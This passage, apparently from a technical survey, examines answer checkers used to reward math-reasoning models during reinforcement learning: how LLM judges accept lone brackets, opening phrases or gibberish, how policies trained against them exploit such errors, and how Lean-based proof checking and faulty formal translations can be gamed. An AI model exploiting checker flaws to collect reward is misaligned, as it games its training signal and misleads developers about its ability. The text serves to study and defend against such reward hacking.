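| Same model, trained to judge | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier | 22.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.8% | 77.9% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The xVerify models were by far the most robust. Huang and colleagues suspect that misleading text is more likely to cause errors in a checker that writes out its reasoning, which xVerify does not do. But none of their training runs used xVerify, and a policy trained against it may produce triggers that nobody prepared in advance.

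The test also failed to predict which checker a policy would exploit. The untrained reasoning model accepted gibberish twice as often as the trained version, yet the policy trained on its rewards never exploited this error. Perhaps the policy didn't produce gibberish often enough to reach it.

### Why these errors are easier to reach

Most false positives of a symbolic checker depend on the reference answer. For example, a policy can get 11/2 accepted for 1/12 only on a question whose reference answer is 1/12. A bracket or an opening phrase that fools a language model checker requires no mathematics and works on nearly every question, including those the policy can't solve, where a single accepted answer earns the largest advantage. The small multiplication experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that training favours this kind of shared mistake.

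A developer can block the known triggers with little effort by rejecting empty answers and consulting the language model only when the answer parses as a complete expression. This filter would reject a lone bracket, but it would also reject an answer such as "odd". Ordinary language was the most common reason for the rejections that Xu and colleagues examined, so a stricter filter leaves fewer right answers for the language model to recover.

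### Proofs that a program can check

A program can always check whether a given text is a formal proof that two expressions are equal, even where no program can decide whether they are equal. The proof is finite, and the program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof or how, so an unreliable language model can search for the proof without making the check unreliable.

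To compare two answers this way, a checker has to:

1. translate the reference and the policy's answer into Lean;
2. state that they are equal, with the type of every variable and the conditions given in the problem;
3. search for a proof of that statement;
4. accept the answer only if the kernel accepts the proof.

If the answer is sec²y and the reference is tan²y + 1, the statement in Lean would be that 1/cos²y = tan²y + 1 for every real y with cos y ≠ 0.

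The second step makes conditions such as x ≥ 0 part of the statement, so there is no need to guess what a variable stands for.

### Restricted proof search

In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a checker of this kind, which they call restricted propositional equivalence. It tries five of Lean's automatic methods in turn. The first checks whether the two sides become identical once their definitions are unfolded. The second evaluates numerical expressions, and the third puts polynomials into a normal form. The fourth rewrites the expressions using theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fifth is a general search.

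The test used 300 model answers that people had already judged. One language model extracted the answers and another, DeepSeek-V3, translated them into Lean. The checker accepted 138 of the 142 right answers (97.18%) and rejected all 158 wrong ones. With only 138 acceptances, the true share of accepted answers that are wrong could still be about 2%.

Two of the four mistakes came from extracting an intermediate result instead of the final answer. In the third, the answer was 0.4667 and the reference was 7/15. These are not equal, so the checker was right by the definition used here. The last was the only failure to find a proof, as the checker could not show that x²/3 + y²/4 − 1 = 0 and x²/3 + y²/4 = 1 are the same equation, although this takes one step of school algebra.

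A stronger prover would accept answers that only restate the question, so Liu and colleagues deliberately limit their checker to five methods to make it reject them. When a question asked for the solution of an inequality and the reference answer was "x < 2 or x > 3", the checker rejected "all x with x² − 5x + 6 > 0".

This approach relies on the proof search being too weak to show that a restated question equals the correct answer, so it also rejects genuine answers that are hard to prove equal. A new version of Lean's library might let the search prove more equalities and so accept answers that restate the question. A separate rule about the form of the answer would be more predictable.

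*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) tries a fixed set of automatic methods, then asks a language model for a proof. If Lean rejects the proof, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a set number of rounds. This should find more equalities than five fixed methods can, but it loses the protection against copied questions.

### Errors in translation

Lean's kernel checks the proof of a statement, but the statement may not mean what the policy wrote. A faulty translation can therefore make a wrong answer provable. In Mathlib, for instance, division by zero gives 0 instead of being undefined.

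| Translation | What Lean can prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 as a division of natural numbers | 1/2 = 0 | The result is rounded down |
| 1/(x − x) for real x | 1/(x − x) = 0 | Division by zero gives 0 |
| √(−4) as a real square root | √(−4) = 0 | Real roots of negative numbers are 0 |
| A natural number x with x < 0 | Any equality at all | No such x exists |

The same convention can also make a right answer unprovable. If the translator leaves out the condition cos y ≠ 0 in the example above, the statement is false, because at y = π/2 the left side becomes 1/0, which Lean defines as 0, and the right side becomes 0² + 1 = 1.

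The failure in the last row of the table is the most dangerous for training. If the translator makes a problem's conditions contradictory, every answer has a valid proof, so the policy is rewarded whatever answer it gives.

Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an audit of five benchmarks of formal statements that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them proved mechanically. The problems included statements that are vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. The survey also cites a checker that formalises answers before proving them and has a precision of 84.5%. About 155 of every 1,000 answers it accepts are therefore wrong, compared with at most 10 for rule-based checkers on ordinary answers. The kernel accepts only valid proofs, so these errors must come from outside the proof, most likely from translating the answers into formal statements.

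A developer can use a second language model to check whether the translation is faithful. The prompt in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) instructs a model to ignore the proof, list the variables, conditions and conclusion of both the original problem and the Lean statement, and decide whether they match exactly. The verdict then depends on a language model again, with some of the weaknesses described above.

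The risk is smaller for the problem's conditions and the reference. They stay the same throughout training, so people can check their translation once, in advance. Only the policy's answer needs a new translation each time. If the translator never sees the reference, it can't turn a lone bracket into {0.3}. The checker doesn't need a language model to translate answers that an ordinary parser can read.

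### Proving that two answers differ

Failing to find a proof that two answers are equal doesn't show that they differ. The checker can also search for a proof that they differ, for example by finding non-overlapping bounds on their values at a single point, so that it has a proof for either verdict. If it finds neither proof, it returns "unknown".

As shown earlier, any given proof system cannot prove some true equalities in Richardson's class. In practice, "unknown" will nearly always mean that the search ran out of time or that its methods were too weak, as with the two forms of the equation above.

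With two kinds of certificate, a developer can count how many rewards of 0 went to provably wrong answers and how many went to answers the checker couldn't settle.

### Letting the policy write the proof

Finding the proof can also be the policy's task. Liu and colleagues describe a setting in which a model must give an answer in Lean, together with a proof that the answer satisfies the problem's conditions. The kernel then confirms that the answer is correct without comparing it with a reference.

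This was much harder for the models than proving a known answer. On 387 problems from MATH-500, the best model solved 23.77%, whereas the best result for proving the reference answer correct was 47.55%.

In this setting, a model can also submit an answer that just restates the question. One model submitted answers with valid proofs for 41.05% of problems from the Putnam competition for university students, but the restricted equivalence check accepted none of them. Some may have been good answers that the check was too weak to confirm. But Liu and colleagues warn that a model can build an answer directly from the problem's conditions, and such an answer is useless even though its proof is valid. So even if every answer has a proof, the developer needs a reference answer or a rule about form to decide what counts as an answer.

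In a stricter version, the model must derive the answer step by step from the conditions. The share of proved but unacceptable answers fell to about 1% or less in this version. The best result on MATH-500 was also lower, at 15.50%, though a different model produced it.

### Cost per answer

Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge the 6,122 answers in their test set, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that price, judging 5.3 million outputs, the number in the main *DeepSeek-R1* run, would cost about $11,000. A small model that runs on the developer's own machines is cheaper; TinyV, for example, adds 6% overhead.

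Proof search has less convenient running times. It can stop as soon as it finds a proof, but a wrong answer has no proof of equality, so the search runs until its time limit. At 10 seconds per answer, checking 5.3 million answers would take about 610 days on one processor, or 15 hours on 1,000.

A checker can avoid most of this work by first evaluating both answers numerically with guaranteed error bounds, then applying the exact methods for fractions, roots and polynomials. Proof search is then needed only for answers that agree with the reference to many digits and that no simpler method can confirm. Few wrong answers reach this step.
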